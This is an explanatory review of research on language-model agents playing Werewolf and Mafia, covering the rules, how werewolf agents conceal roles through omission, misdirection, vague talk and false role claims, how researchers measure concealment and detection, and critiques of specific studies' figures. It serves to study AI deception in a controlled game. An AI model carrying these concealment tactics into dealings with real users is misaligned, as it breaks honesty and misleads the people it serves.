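# Role concealment and role inference by language-model agents playing Werewolf

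## The game of Werewolf and the two skills it demands

Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a hidden-role game run by a moderator, who secretly deals each player a role at the start. A few players become werewolves, who learn who their partners are and kill one player every night. By day all surviving players, including the werewolves, discuss who the werewolves might be and then vote to remove one suspect. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) traces the game to a Russian game that Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986, and describes it as a conflict between an informed minority and an uninformed majority.

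Researchers have had language models play Werewolf since 2023, partly because the program that runs the game stores every player's true role. This lets researchers check afterwards who stayed hidden and who guessed right, which is rarely possible with ordinary conversations that may involve deception.

### Rules and roles

Groups play Werewolf with many rosters and house rules, so it helps to fix one version: eight players, of whom two are werewolves, one is the Seer, one is the Doctor and four are ordinary villagers. The six who are not werewolves form the village side, special powers or not. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), a framework for matches between Gemini and GPT models, uses this roster. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe the same roster on Kaggle's platform for contests between models, and the finer rules below are theirs. A round goes as follows:

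1. At night the Doctor picks one other player to protect, never the same one two nights running. The Seer picks a player and learns that player's role. The two werewolves choose a victim, who dies unless the Doctor picked the same person.
2. In the morning the moderator announces the death and reveals the dead player's role.
3. The survivors speak in turn, for at most two cycles, with a different player opening each day.
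4. They vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game (this is exile), and the moderator reveals that role too. After a tie nobody leaves.

The village side wins once both werewolves are gone. The werewolves win once they are as numerous as the village side, which can then no longer outvote them.

Players may say anything during the discussion. A role claim is a player's public statement, true or false, of their own role, and nobody can prove one when it is made. A Seer who announces that player 3 is a werewolf sounds just like a werewolf who claims to be the Seer and accuses an innocent player. Players get proof only when the moderator reveals a role after the vote.

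Other studies use different versions of Werewolf. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) uses a seven-player version that includes a guard and a witch with one antidote and one poison. To win in this version, the village side also needs at least one ordinary villager alive at the end.

### What a language-model agent sees

A language model takes in text and returns text, so to play Werewolf it needs a program that supplies the rules, keeps track of events and carries out its moves. The agent is the model together with its prompts, memory and other modules.

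In Game Arena, the program assembles a prompt each time the agent has to act. The prompt begins with the rules, the agent's own role and an instruction to put the team's victory above personal survival. It then lists who is alive, how earlier votes went, and any private information the agent has from its role, such as the Seer's results. Next is a log of every event the agent has observed and its own earlier reasoning. The prompt ends with the current task, such as casting a vote or writing a message to the group. The model answers in two fields, one for reasoning that no other player sees and one for the move itself. Agents in *Werewolf Arena* also write themselves a summary at the end of each round, and they bid for the next turn to speak instead of waiting for it.

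The private field lets researchers compare what the agent wrote to itself with what it told the group. They can't tell from the game whether the private text faithfully reflects how the model arrived at its move.

### Hiding, lying and inferring

Concealment means keeping the other players from believing that one is a werewolf. It comes in degrees and can succeed without eliminating all suspicion. A villager who knows only their own role knows that two of the seven other players are werewolves, so each starts with a 2/7 probability of being one, about 29%. A werewolf whom the villagers still rate at 29% after a day of talk has concealed their role successfully. Kao and Vats (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, measure something similar from outside the game. They treat the mafia as better hidden when a separate detector is less accurate at predicting who the mafia are.

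Lying is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. Under this definition, it is not lying to keep silent, ask a question, or say something true in order to mislead (which philosophers call paltering). A werewolf can get through a whole day using only these methods. For example, it can cast suspicion on player 5 without saying anything false by correctly pointing out that player 5 switched votes at the last moment, asking what the others make of that, and then voting with the majority.

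Some philosophers reject the narrow definition and count deliberate withholding as lying too, which makes lying and intentional deception the same thing. For Werewolf the narrow version is handier, because it allows a researcher to count false sentences separately from success at hiding. (Read strictly, it also says that one cannot lie to something one takes for a robot, which would leave models playing each other unable to lie at all. Research on the game has to set that clause aside.)

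*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents playing Among Us, a related game with hidden impostors, deceived mainly by equivocation, meaning vague or misleading statements that leave room for denial. Equivocation made up over 90% of their deception in won and lost games alike, while outright falsification made up about 2%. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since two human labellers agreed 73% of the time and Gemini agreed with the humans 86% of the time. But the gap is too wide for moderate labelling error to close.

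Players make two kinds of inference. In role inference, a player estimates the hidden roles or sides of other players from what they say and do. The right answer is fixed once the moderator deals the roles. In suspicion inference, a player estimates whom the others suspect, including whether they suspect that player, and the right answer can change with every speech. A villager may be certain, and correct, that player 2 is a werewolf and still fail to notice that the other players are about to exile the villager.

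Social influence, which means changing other players' votes or beliefs through what one says, is distinct from concealing and inferring roles. A Seer who has found a werewolf no longer needs to infer that player's role but still needs enough votes to exile them. *Werewolf Arena* records games in which the Seer correctly named a werewolf but the group exiled the Seer.

### What the werewolves already know

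Werewolves know who the other werewolves are, and since there are only two sides, they know everyone's side from the first night on. The table shows how many role assignments are consistent with what each player knows before anybody has acted (our calculation from the roster).

| Seat | Knows at the start | Possible assignments of the other roles | Possible werewolf pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
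| Villager | own role | 420 | 21 |
| Seer or Doctor | own role | 105 | 21 |
| Werewolf | own role and partner | 30 | 1 |

A werewolf never has to find the werewolves, which is what detection usually means in this game, but it doesn't know which of the six village-side players are the Seer and the Doctor, or whom the other players suspect. The Seer can expose a werewolf with a single announcement, so the werewolves want to kill the Seer first. They also need to judge the group's suspicions, because defending an accused partner draws attention if the group has already made up its mind, and protesting innocence when nobody is suspicious may start the suspicion.

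Village-side players also need suspicion inference. The Seer in particular has to judge whether the group will believe an announcement, because the werewolves will also learn from it whom to kill next. But only the village side has to work out who is on which side.

Comparing a model's win rates as werewolf and as villager can mislead about how well it deceives and detects. The two roles involve different tasks and different information, and the rules may favour one side from the start. A model that wins often as a werewolf and seldom as a villager may therefore not be good at deception or bad at detection.

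### What blind voting would yield

How much they favour one side can be worked out exactly for a stripped-down game. Take eight players and two werewolves, with no Seer and no Doctor. The werewolves kill on the first night and on every night after it, and each day's vote exiles one player completely at random. Write the state at the start of a day as (werewolves, others). The first kill leaves (2,5). The village's chance of winning follows by working backwards from the end (own arithmetic):

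- From (1,2), the vote hits the werewolf with probability 1/3 and the village wins. Otherwise one werewolf faces one villager and the werewolf wins. The chance is 1/3.
- From (1,4), the vote hits the werewolf with probability 1/5. Otherwise the night kill brings the game to (1,2). The chance is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.
- From (2,3), the vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/5, and the night kill then leads to (1,2). If it hits anyone else, the sides are equal and the werewolves win. The chance is 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.
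- From (2,5), the vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/7 and the game moves to (1,4). Otherwise it moves to (2,3). The chance is 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 24/105 = 8/35.

If players vote at random in an eight-player game, the village wins about 23% of the time, although it starts with three times as many players as the werewolves. Wang's recursion gives the exact probability as 8/35. *Werewolf Statistics*, a 1997 web page of simulation results, reports a village win rate of 0.229 for the same game, which it lists under nine players because it counts the moderator.

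Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a reason to take the assumption of random voting seriously. If the werewolves talk and vote exactly as villagers would, nothing distinguishes them, and no voting scheme can do better than chance. The villagers can always force a random vote while they are the majority. Everyone names a number, the sum modulo the number of players picks the victim, and all villagers vote accordingly. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) stresses that civilians must be in the majority; in the version here, the game ends as soon as they are not. A village without a Seer can therefore expect to win roughly 23% of games against werewolves who conceal their role perfectly.

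Migdał adds that the argument no longer holds once a player's behaviour gives any sign of their side, such as blushing when accused. Language models also give such signs. In *Werewolf Arena*, the villagers played by Gemini 1.5 Pro often found GPT-4's werewolves suspicious because they were wordy and indirect.

The baseline is also sensitive to group size. Adding one villager lowers the village's chance to 0.157 in the 1997 simulations, because the village still gets at most three votes and each vote has one more innocent target. For large groups, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) found in *Mafia* that a number of werewolves on the order of the square root of all players is enough for an even contest. When the village has detectives, their version of the Seer, the werewolves need a fixed share of the group. Wang objects that the detective game allows private conversations, which ordinary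 play does not, so the second result carries over less directly.

*Werewolf Arena* also reports simulations of the eight-player game without debate. When players exchange no information, the village wins 1.2% of 100,000 games. This is far below 23%, mainly because players in these simulations draw their votes independently and exile needs a majority, so on most days nobody is exiled while the werewolves keep killing. When a Seer announces every werewolf found and villagers always believe it, the reported village win rate is 100%. That can't be quite right under the published procedure, since a random kill removes the Seer on the first night in about one game in seven (own arithmetic). It is still plausible that a trusted Seer greatly improves the village's chances.

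The village's win rate in these simulations ranges from about 1% to nearly 100% depending on the setup, even though the simulated players do no reasoning. The setup also affects win rates among real agents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that rule changes alone lowered the village's win rate from 73.4% to 56.7% when the same model played all eight seats. A 30% win rate is therefore better than chance in the stripped-down version of the game but very poor in a version with a Seer whom everyone believes.

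### One ability or several

It is an open question whether models that are good at hiding a werewolf role are also good at inferring other players' roles and suspicions, and why.

Concealing a role and inferring the roles of others might draw on a single ability. The best evidence comes from people. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews experiments with an interactive task in which participants both lied and judged the lies of others. Better liars were better lie detectors, and the link seemed independent of cognitive and emotional intelligence. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports the same correlation. An intuitive explanation is that being able to imagine how a statement will strike a listener helps a person both to lie and to detect lies. We can't tell from human data whether anything similar holds for language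 models.

A second answer is that agents deceive better than they detect deception. *WOLF* (2025), a study of lying and lie detection in Werewolf, infers this pattern from several earlier games. Kao and Vats found that their detector identified the mafia less accurately in 35 games between GPT-4o agents than in 28 games between humans. This is evidence that the agents hide their roles well, but it does not show how well they would infer the roles of others.

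Finally, role concealment and role inference may be separate skills, which a model can have in any combination. *WOLF* also cites earlier work in which some models excelled at persuasion and others at deduction, and *Beyond Survival* (2025) tests role inference and deception reasoning as distinct abilities.

Every model could be better at hiding its own role than at inferring others' roles, and the best hider could still be the best at inferring, because the first claim compares skills within a model and the second compares rankings across models. Only the claim that hiding and inferring are separate skills implies that the two rankings are not correlated. Testing that claim requires scores for both skills from the same models, under rules whose effect on each side is known.

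## Hiding the werewolf role: what it consists of and how it is measured

A werewolf's score for hiding its role depends on what researchers count as hiding and who judges it. Werewolves in game transcripts use a few recognisable methods to hide. Researchers measure their success in four main ways, which can give conflicting results for the same werewolf.

### What werewolves do to stay hidden

Omission is leaving out something that would change how listeners see the situation. *WOLF* gives the example of a werewolf that privately notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, then tells the group that Raj's hesitation is suspicious. The werewolf omits its view of Emma, and its remark about Raj is a diversion that shifts the group's attention to him.

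A werewolf can also divert attention by attacking the evidence. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 Chinese-language games between twelve models. In one game, two players each claimed to have checked player 5 and found them good, and a werewolf called this "too much of a coincidence". The game had only one Seer, so at least one claim was false, and a villager could reasonably have said the same thing as the werewolf.

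Vague talk gives the others nothing to disprove. In a game that Kao and Vats simulated, a mafia player called River kept urging the group to re-evaluate quieter players and study voting patterns, but never voiced a concrete suspicion of anyone. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* found that vagueness dominated in 1,100 games of Among Us played by Llama 3.2 agents. The agents deceived more under social pressure, but deceiving more was not reliably linked to winning.

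A false role claim is the boldest method and the only one here that always involves a false statement. A werewolf claims to be the Seer and reports an invented result, for example that its partner is innocent. The real Seer can then contradict it. The Chinese games include a wolf king, a werewolf who can shoot another player when it dies. The wolf king imitates special roles so often that Cui and colleagues left its speeches out of their main comparison.

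Werewolves can also hide by voting with the majority, which is usually safe because a lone dissenter has to explain their vote. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) made this unsafe by adding a Jester, who wins if the group exiles them, while both other sides lose. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 still voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, although their prompts warned that a suspicious player might be the Jester. It is unclear from the votes alone whether these werewolves wanted to blend in or simply followed the group's suspicions.

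Finally, a werewolf may try to look like a villager by voting against a partner who is going to lose anyway. This tactic is hard for an observer to identify. When River voted for a player called Ronny, the model that Kao and Vats used to read the transcripts interpreted the vote as a mafia member distancing himself from a doomed partner, but Ronny was an innocent bystander. Kao and Vats consider votes between partners unusual because each one brings the mafia closer to defeat.

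The mix of methods seems to depend on the model. When Mittal had players label their own statements, DeepSeek-V3.1's Jesters labeled about 62% of theirs as fabrication, while GPT-4.1 never used that label and Llama-3.3-70B relied on misdirection. The models may have applied the fabrication label differently, but these results are still a reason not to assume that the low rate of outright falsification in Among Us holds for other models.

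### Four ways of measuring it

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | whether, or for how long, a werewolf escapes exile | how much suspicion the werewolf drew on the way |
| Suspicion from peers | how suspicious the other players say they find a player | how good those players are at judging, and how much they suspect innocent players |
| Outside reader | how often somebody with only the transcript names the werewolves | the reader's own skill |
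| Self-labels | how many of its own statements an agent calls deceptive | whether the label is right and whether anyone believed the statement |

Survival is the easiest of these to count, but it can mislead, because a werewolf whom everybody suspects, or who has accidentally disclosed its role, survives the day if the votes split. Survival in any one game also depends partly on chance. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved games at the start of each day and replayed the day with the same model and nothing reworded. Between 14% and 16% of the other players' votes changed.

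None of the four measures shows whether a statement is false. Cui and colleagues say this of their own data, in which they know every speaker's role but have not checked whether the statements are true. Because a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, the studies that treat everything a werewolf says as a lie measure how werewolves talk in general rather than how they lie.

### How WOLF rates every statement

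*WOLF* combines self-labels with suspicion from peers. It uses the eight-player roster from the previous section, and players bid for the right to speak. Each contribution to the debate and each explanation of a vote counts as one statement. After a statement:

1. The speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, how confident they are in that judgement, and which type of deception it was: omission, distortion (true information presented misleadingly), misdirection or fabrication.
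2. Every other player privately records whether they think it was deceptive and gives it a suspicion score *s* between 0 (full trust) and 1 (certain deception).
3. The program updates each observer's running suspicion *D* of the speaker:

*D*(new) = 0.7 × *s* + 0.3 × *D*(old)

Suppose an observer's running suspicion of a player is 0.2 and the player then makes a remark that the observer rates 0.9. The suspicion rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Two bland remarks rated 0.2 bring it back down to 0.35 and then 0.24. The score is meant to track trust over a whole game, but the last two statements carry 91% of the weight (own arithmetic). A werewolf who slips early can soon recover on this measure, even if the other players would remember the slip when they vote.

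*WOLF* scores detection by whether a peer's judgement of a statement matches the speaker's own label. A peer who flags a werewolf's statement as deceptive is wrong if the werewolf labelled it honest, and peers get no credit for knowing who the werewolves are.

These are the results by role, with percentages added to the counts of self-labels:

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Average suspicion from peers | Average share of peers who flagged deception |
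| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) | 60.8% | 60.5% |
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) | 47.9% | 49.8% |

Werewolves drew more suspicion than villagers but less than the Seer and the Doctor. According to *WOLF*, this is because those two roles also have something to hide. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before the Seer revealed any results and 48.5% afterwards. Peer suspicion thus partly measures whether a player is holding something back, which is good play for both Seers and werewolves.

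Ordinary villagers, who have no role to hide, labelled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. *WOLF* attributes this to villagers counting hedging and cautious omissions as deception. If so, the self-labels can't be used to count lies.

### Which of WOLF's figures hold up

Several of the published figures contradict each other. The abstract reports 7,320 statements from 100 games, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns. The table by role adds up to 324 statements, and werewolves labelled 76% of theirs deceptive. An average game had 32.4 statements, so 100 games would produce 3,240, and the table may cover only ten games, although its caption gives 100. Another table, by type of deception, covers 710 statements, 60% of them honest, compared with 27% in the table by role.

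The reported accuracy of peers doesn't match the published counts either. The totals are 702 correct flags, 270 correct clearances, 213 false flags and 526 misses, which give an accuracy of 57%, not the reported 52%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, is 77% rather than the reported 72%, and recall, the share of deceptive statements that peers flagged, is 57% rather than the reported 48%.

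A larger problem is that the 71–73% precision in the abstract is no better than an observer would get by flagging every statement without reading it, because speakers had labelled 72% of the judged statements deceptive. The counts do show a weak signal, since peers flagged 57% of the statements that speakers called deceptive and 44% of those that speakers called honest (own arithmetic). This fits another published result, in which a randomly chosen deceptive statement drew more suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one 55–58% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

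The text also says that peers catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but the table shows the opposite. Peers flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and 40.1% of fabrications. There were only 28 fabrications, so the table is weak evidence for any ranking.

The claim that suspicion increasingly focuses on werewolves over time is also doubtful. According to the text, suspicion of werewolves rises from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of villagers and the Doctor stays at 44–46%. But the Doctor's average is 60.8%, which can't come from values in that range. In the table of suspicions at the end of the game, villagers' suspicion of werewolves is 46.0%, lower than their suspicion of the Seer (53.7%) and the Doctor (51.7%).

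The protocol and a modest finding hold up under these checks. In these games, peers could barely tell statements that speakers considered deceptive from the rest, and village-side players with secrets looked about as suspicious as werewolves. The data don't establish how often the werewolves lied, which lies worked best, or whether more days of talk exposed them.

### The same protocol with other models

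Mittal reran the protocol with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B and got very different results. In each of the 60 games, one model played all ten seats: two werewolves, six villagers, a Doctor and a Jester, with no Seer. Depending on the model and condition, werewolves labelled 91–100% of their own statements deceptive and villagers 0–7%. Peers flagged 82–94% of werewolf statements and 8–28% of villager statements. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from 0.70 on the first day to 0.93 by the fifth, while suspicion of villagers stayed between 0.25 and 0.38.

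The werewolves hid very badly by these ratings. Mittal nevertheless concludes that they are better at hiding than they think, because peers flagged slightly fewer of their statements as deceptive than the werewolves did themselves. That comparison is weak evidence when peers flag more than four statements in five.

The results of the games are consistent with the peers' ratings. In a control with GPT-4.1, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, and the village won all 11 games. If the werewolves had been indistinguishable from villagers, the village would have had about a 30% chance of winning each game with ten players and no special roles, based on the recursion in the previous section (own arithmetic). A Doctor improves those odds somewhat, but not plausibly enough to explain 11 wins out of 11.

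The large differences between the two studies are hard to explain because *WOLF* doesn't name the model that played its games, and Mittal changed the roster along with the models. The self-labels give the clearest reason for caution. Under nearly the same instructions, villagers labeled 71% of their own statements deceptive in one study and at most 7% in the other. In the second study, the labels match the assigned roles so closely that the agents may be reporting their role more than judging each statement.

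### What an outside reader can tell

An outside reader has no stake in the game, and the same reader can judge transcripts from different sources, so Kao and Vats used one to compare models with people. Ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, talked in a group chat for two and a half minutes each game day, and each agent chose when to send messages. The human games came from an earlier dataset of paid online participants playing under similar rules. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and guessed which two players were mafia.

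Across all days, it correctly named at least one mafia member in 52.3% of the transcripts from model games and 58.6% of those from human games, compared with 37.8% and 40.3% for random guessing. It correctly named both in 8.1% of the transcripts from model games and 12.6% of those from human games, compared with 2.2% and 2.6% for guessing. Kao and Vats conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

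The results by day for at least one correct name are less uniform. The last column shows how well we calculate a guesser would do in a ten-player game by ruling out everyone the mafia killed at night.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Guessing, without night victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 | 38% |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 | 46% |
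| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 | 52% |

The order reverses on day 4, but there are too few games for this to mean much. The gap is largest on day 1, but it could also easily be chance, since a difference of 15 points between 35 and 28 games has a standard error of about 12 points (own arithmetic). The overall averages are less reliable than they look because they count each game up to four times.

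A low score can mean that the mafia hid well or that the detector was weak. GPT-4-Turbo did worse than guessing on the first day of the model games, which suggests that it was a weak detector. The model games also have much longer transcripts, at about 29,500 words per game compared with 430 for the human games (the average number of messages multiplied by their average length). Kao and Vats rejected the idea that the detector was losing track of the long transcripts because its accuracy rose with every added day. But later days also add votes and night kills, which narrow down the suspects even if the detector ignores what players said, so the rise doesn't show that it coped with the extra text.

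The innocent players may also have looked guilty. The detector found typical mafia behaviour in bystanders such as Ronny, and since GPT-4o controlled all ten players, the two sides may have sounded alike. The mafia would then be well hidden because the other players resembled it, and the same agents might stand out among humans or other models.

Cui and colleagues gave five models single speeches by ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers, with two labelled examples of each, and asked which side the speaker was on. The models were right in 60.8% to 70.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that model werewolves don't generally sound the same as model villagers. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's mafia could have been caught, because those were different games in a different language.

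People can notice part of the difference. Three annotators who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 speeches on scales from 0 to 3. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher on over-explaining in their own defence and 0.32 points higher on presenting themselves as reliable or fair. An automatic word count suggested that werewolves also used more emotional language, but this difference almost disappeared when the Chinese word for "too", as in the werewolf's remark about the coincidence, was excluded.

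A text classifier can identify roles accurately without detecting lies. Trained classifiers separated the werewolf side from the village side in 85.7% of the Chinese speeches, but the same kind of classifier also separated village-side special roles from ordinary villagers, who are on the same side, in 89.8% of cases. That classifier had probably learnt that Seers talk about inspections. The figures may also be too high, because speeches from the same game could appear in both the training and the test data.

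Mittal also used an outside reader, DeepSeek-V3.1, which read the finished games and identified the Jester correctly 25% of the time. This result can't establish Mittal's conclusion that the transcripts contain nothing to distinguish a Jester from a werewolf, because a better reader might find a difference, just as a better reader might identify GPT-4o's mafia.

### Whether manner of speech affects trust

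Any of these ratings might reflect how a player talks more than what the player says. If so, a werewolf could gain trust through polish or courtesy alone. Li and colleagues tested this in seven-player games in which DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model played every seat. Their program records the content of a speech in structured form, for instance that player 7 recommends voting against player 1, and then turns it into a sentence. The researchers could therefore change the wording but keep the content. They replayed each day from a saved checkpoint with one player's speeches reworded, and compared the outcome with replays without any changes.

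In the first experiment, a speaker used either simpler or richer language throughout the day. For example, the simpler version might use "shut down the Seer's info" where the richer one used "stifle the Seer's information". Two researchers and two models could tell the two versions apart in every pair of passages they compared. The players' trust in the speaker changed by no more than 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Simpler and richer wording each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

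The second experiment made speakers uniformly blunt, uniformly friendly ("let's stick together on this one"), or friendly only to certain listeners. Trust again barely changed, and no effect on votes or night actions remained significant after correction. An exploratory analysis suggested that uniform friendliness lowered the village side's trust in the speaker by 0.08 points out of 10.

Werewolves in ordinary play didn't rely on courtesy to hide their role either. In 30 separate games without rewording, 87% of their utterances were blunt, compared with 88% of the villagers', so their level of courtesy didn't reveal their role.

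The tests cover only one model and the effects of a single day. They also don't isolate what rewording does for a werewolf, because the reworded speaker could have any role. Still, they make it unlikely that vocabulary or friendliness explains much of these agents' trust in one another. This result is compatible with the criticism in *Werewolf Arena* that GPT-4's werewolves were wordy and indirect, because the rewrites were not supposed to add length or change how certain a speaker sounded.

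The effect of vague talk remains untested. Li and colleagues tried indirect rewrites, in which the accusation that a player looks like a wolf protecting a partner became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Both researchers judged the meaning intact in only 1 of 13 such rewrites, so they dropped this style from the experiment. They also dropped polite hedging, because it changes how firmly the speaker commits to a claim. Vague talk conveys less than clear talk, so an experiment that holds content fixed can't measure what a werewolf gains from it.

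## Inferring who the werewolves are

A villager in the eight-player game starts with 21 possible pairs of werewolves and has to narrow them down by watching the other players. The task resembles that of the outside reader in the previous section, except that the villager knows they are innocent themselves and has to act on a guess that the werewolves are trying to influence.

### What a villager can go on

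The moderator's announcements are the only certain evidence. Once a dead player's role is public, a villager can review what the others said about that player and how they voted. Someone who spent the day accusing the Doctor looks more suspicious, and so does someone who defended a werewolf.

Role claims can contradict each other, as when two players claim to be the only Seer. Votes are ambiguous, since werewolves sometimes vote out a partner and villagers can be mistaken. Night deaths may show whom the werewolves feared. If player 4 dies the night after accusing player 6, that is evidence against player 6, although the werewolves could have killed player 4 to cast suspicion on player 6.

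How much a player talks is a poor clue to their role. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) describes one earlier study in which deceivers wrote more than truth-tellers and another, of 1,192 Chinese Mafia games, in which deceivers wrote less.

### Two players claim to be the Seer

In a hypothetical eight-player game, Player 8 is a villager trying to identify the two werewolves. Each of the other seven players has a 2/7 (29%) chance of being one. Player 7 dies on the first night, and the moderator reveals that Player 7 was a villager. Both werewolves must be among the six other surviving players, so the probability for each rises to 2/6 (33%).

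Player 1 then claims to be the Seer and to have found that player 2 is a werewolf. Player 2 replies that player 1 is lying and claims to be the real Seer. If only Seers and werewolves ever claim to be the Seer, there are three explanations. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation after the exchange is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the exchange if that explanation is true.

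| Explanation | Before | Chance of this exchange | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 is the Seer, 2 is a werewolf | 1/15 | 6% | 60% |
| 2 is the Seer, 1 is a werewolf | 1/15 | 3% | 30% |
| Both are werewolves | 1/15 | 1% | 10% |

The chances in the third column are calculated from made-up rates of player behavior. In the first row, the Seer had a 14% chance of checking player 2, who was one of seven possible players, and an exposed werewolf responds by claiming to be the Seer 42% of the time, which gives 6%. In the second, a werewolf opens with an invented accusation 15% of the time and has a one-in-five chance of picking the Seer from the five living village-side players, which gives 3%. The chance in the third row is low because werewolves rarely accuse their partners.

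The probability that player 1 is the Seer has risen from 17% to 60%, and the probability that player 1 is a werewolf has risen from 33% to 40%. Both can rise because the claim rules out that player 1 is a villager or the Doctor. This is why Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, track a probability for every role instead of a single suspicion score.

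The group exiles player 2, and the moderator reveals that player 2 was a werewolf. This rules out the second explanation and leaves the other two at 6 to 1. Player 8 now remembers that player 3 voted against player 1. If a werewolf whose partner is in danger is twice as likely as a village-side player to vote this way, player 3's weight doubles, which gives 35% after rescaling. The remaining werewolf then kills player 1, whom the moderator reveals as the Seer, so the two claimants can't both have been werewolves.

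| Player 8's probability that each is a werewolf | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Players 4, 5 and 6, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first night | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the two Seer claims | 40% | 70% | 23% | 23% |
| After player 2's role is public | 14% | 100% | 21% | 21% |
| After considering player 3's vote | 12% | 100% | 35% | 18% |
| After player 1's role is public | 0% | 100% | 40% | 20% |

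Even with a dead werewolf and a confirmed Seer, the best guess about the second werewolf is wrong three times in five. The probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed habits. If werewolves opened with invented accusations 30% of the time instead of 15%, the two single-werewolf explanations would be equally likely after the claims, at 46% each. A player using Bayes' rule still has to judge how often werewolves lie in this way.

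### Scoring an agent's guesses

Researchers can ask an agent for everyone's role, look at whom it votes for, or have it name the exact werewolf pair. Each measure has a different score that an agent could reach without any insight. These are the values for one villager among eight players before the first death (own arithmetic):

| Measure | Strategy without insight | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
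| Players placed on the correct side | call everyone innocent | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Vote hits a werewolf | vote at random | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| At least one of two names is correct | name two players at random | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Both names are correct | name two players at random | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| F1 for the set of werewolves | call everyone a werewolf | 0.44 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here for the players the agent names as werewolves. An agent gets no credit for calling everyone innocent, but it can raise its score by naming too many players. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use F1 in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* to follow a villager's beliefs from day to day, and report that fine-tuning improves those beliefs.

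When researchers ask an agent which side each player is on, it can score 71% by correctly identifying five innocent players while missing both werewolves, which is useless to the village. Votes avoid this problem but reveal only one suspect, and an agent may vote with the group even when it has made a better deduction. Naming the exact pair of werewolves is the hardest of these tests to pass by luck, but one correct name scores the same as none, so researchers need many games to distinguish two decent agents. The chance baselines for all these measures also change as players die, so scores may improve from day 1 to day 3 without any better reasoning.

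*WOLF* scores lie detection, which is a different task from inferring roles. A Doctor who claims to be a villager is lying but belongs to the village side. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tests whether models can judge the truth of statements in a Werewolf variant. Players' roles can change overnight in this variant, so a player can sincerely claim a role they no longer have. A model that judges the claim false is correct, even though the player didn't lie and may not be a werewolf.

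### Early tests on human games

In *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, Yoo and Kim (2024) had models read Mafia games between people. The games came from *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022), and each had two mafia members and no special roles. Yoo and Kim cut 15 test games into 31 transcripts, each ending after a day's vote, and withheld the roles of dead players. GPT-4 had to name both mafia members without training on such games.

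GPT-4 named at least one werewolf correctly in 80.65% of transcripts (25 of 31) and both in 19.35% (6 of 31). BERT, an older kind of language model, reached 56% and 10% after training on 23 other games, and GPT-3.5 reached 42% and 0%. Yoo and Kim put random guessing at 33% and 1.7%, but they calculated this with twelve possible players, although the average game had fewer than ten. With ten players, random guessing would reach 38% and 2.2% (own arithmetic). GPT-4 is still clearly better than chance at naming at least one werewolf.

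The comparison with people is weaker. When GPT-4 had to name one living player, it was right 45% of the time, while 31% of the innocent players' votes were for a mafia member, according to the table (the text gives 29%). GPT-4 saw all of the day's votes, which no voter had seen when deciding. Yoo and Kim point out that it was also under no pressure from the group. GPT-4's lead grows with each day, but the last day's figures come from four games.

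Yoo and Kim also tested which evidence mattered. GPT-4 named at least one mafia member in 65% of transcripts when the votes were removed, but in only 23%, which is below chance, when it saw nothing but the votes. The conversation therefore helped, and GPT-4 seems to have needed it to make sense of the votes. Its written reasons were less reliable than its answers. In one case it correctly named both mafia members but assumed without grounds that an exiled player had been innocent.

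These results were promising for 2024, but 15 games are too few to settle how well GPT-4 finds deceivers.

### Constraints and accusations

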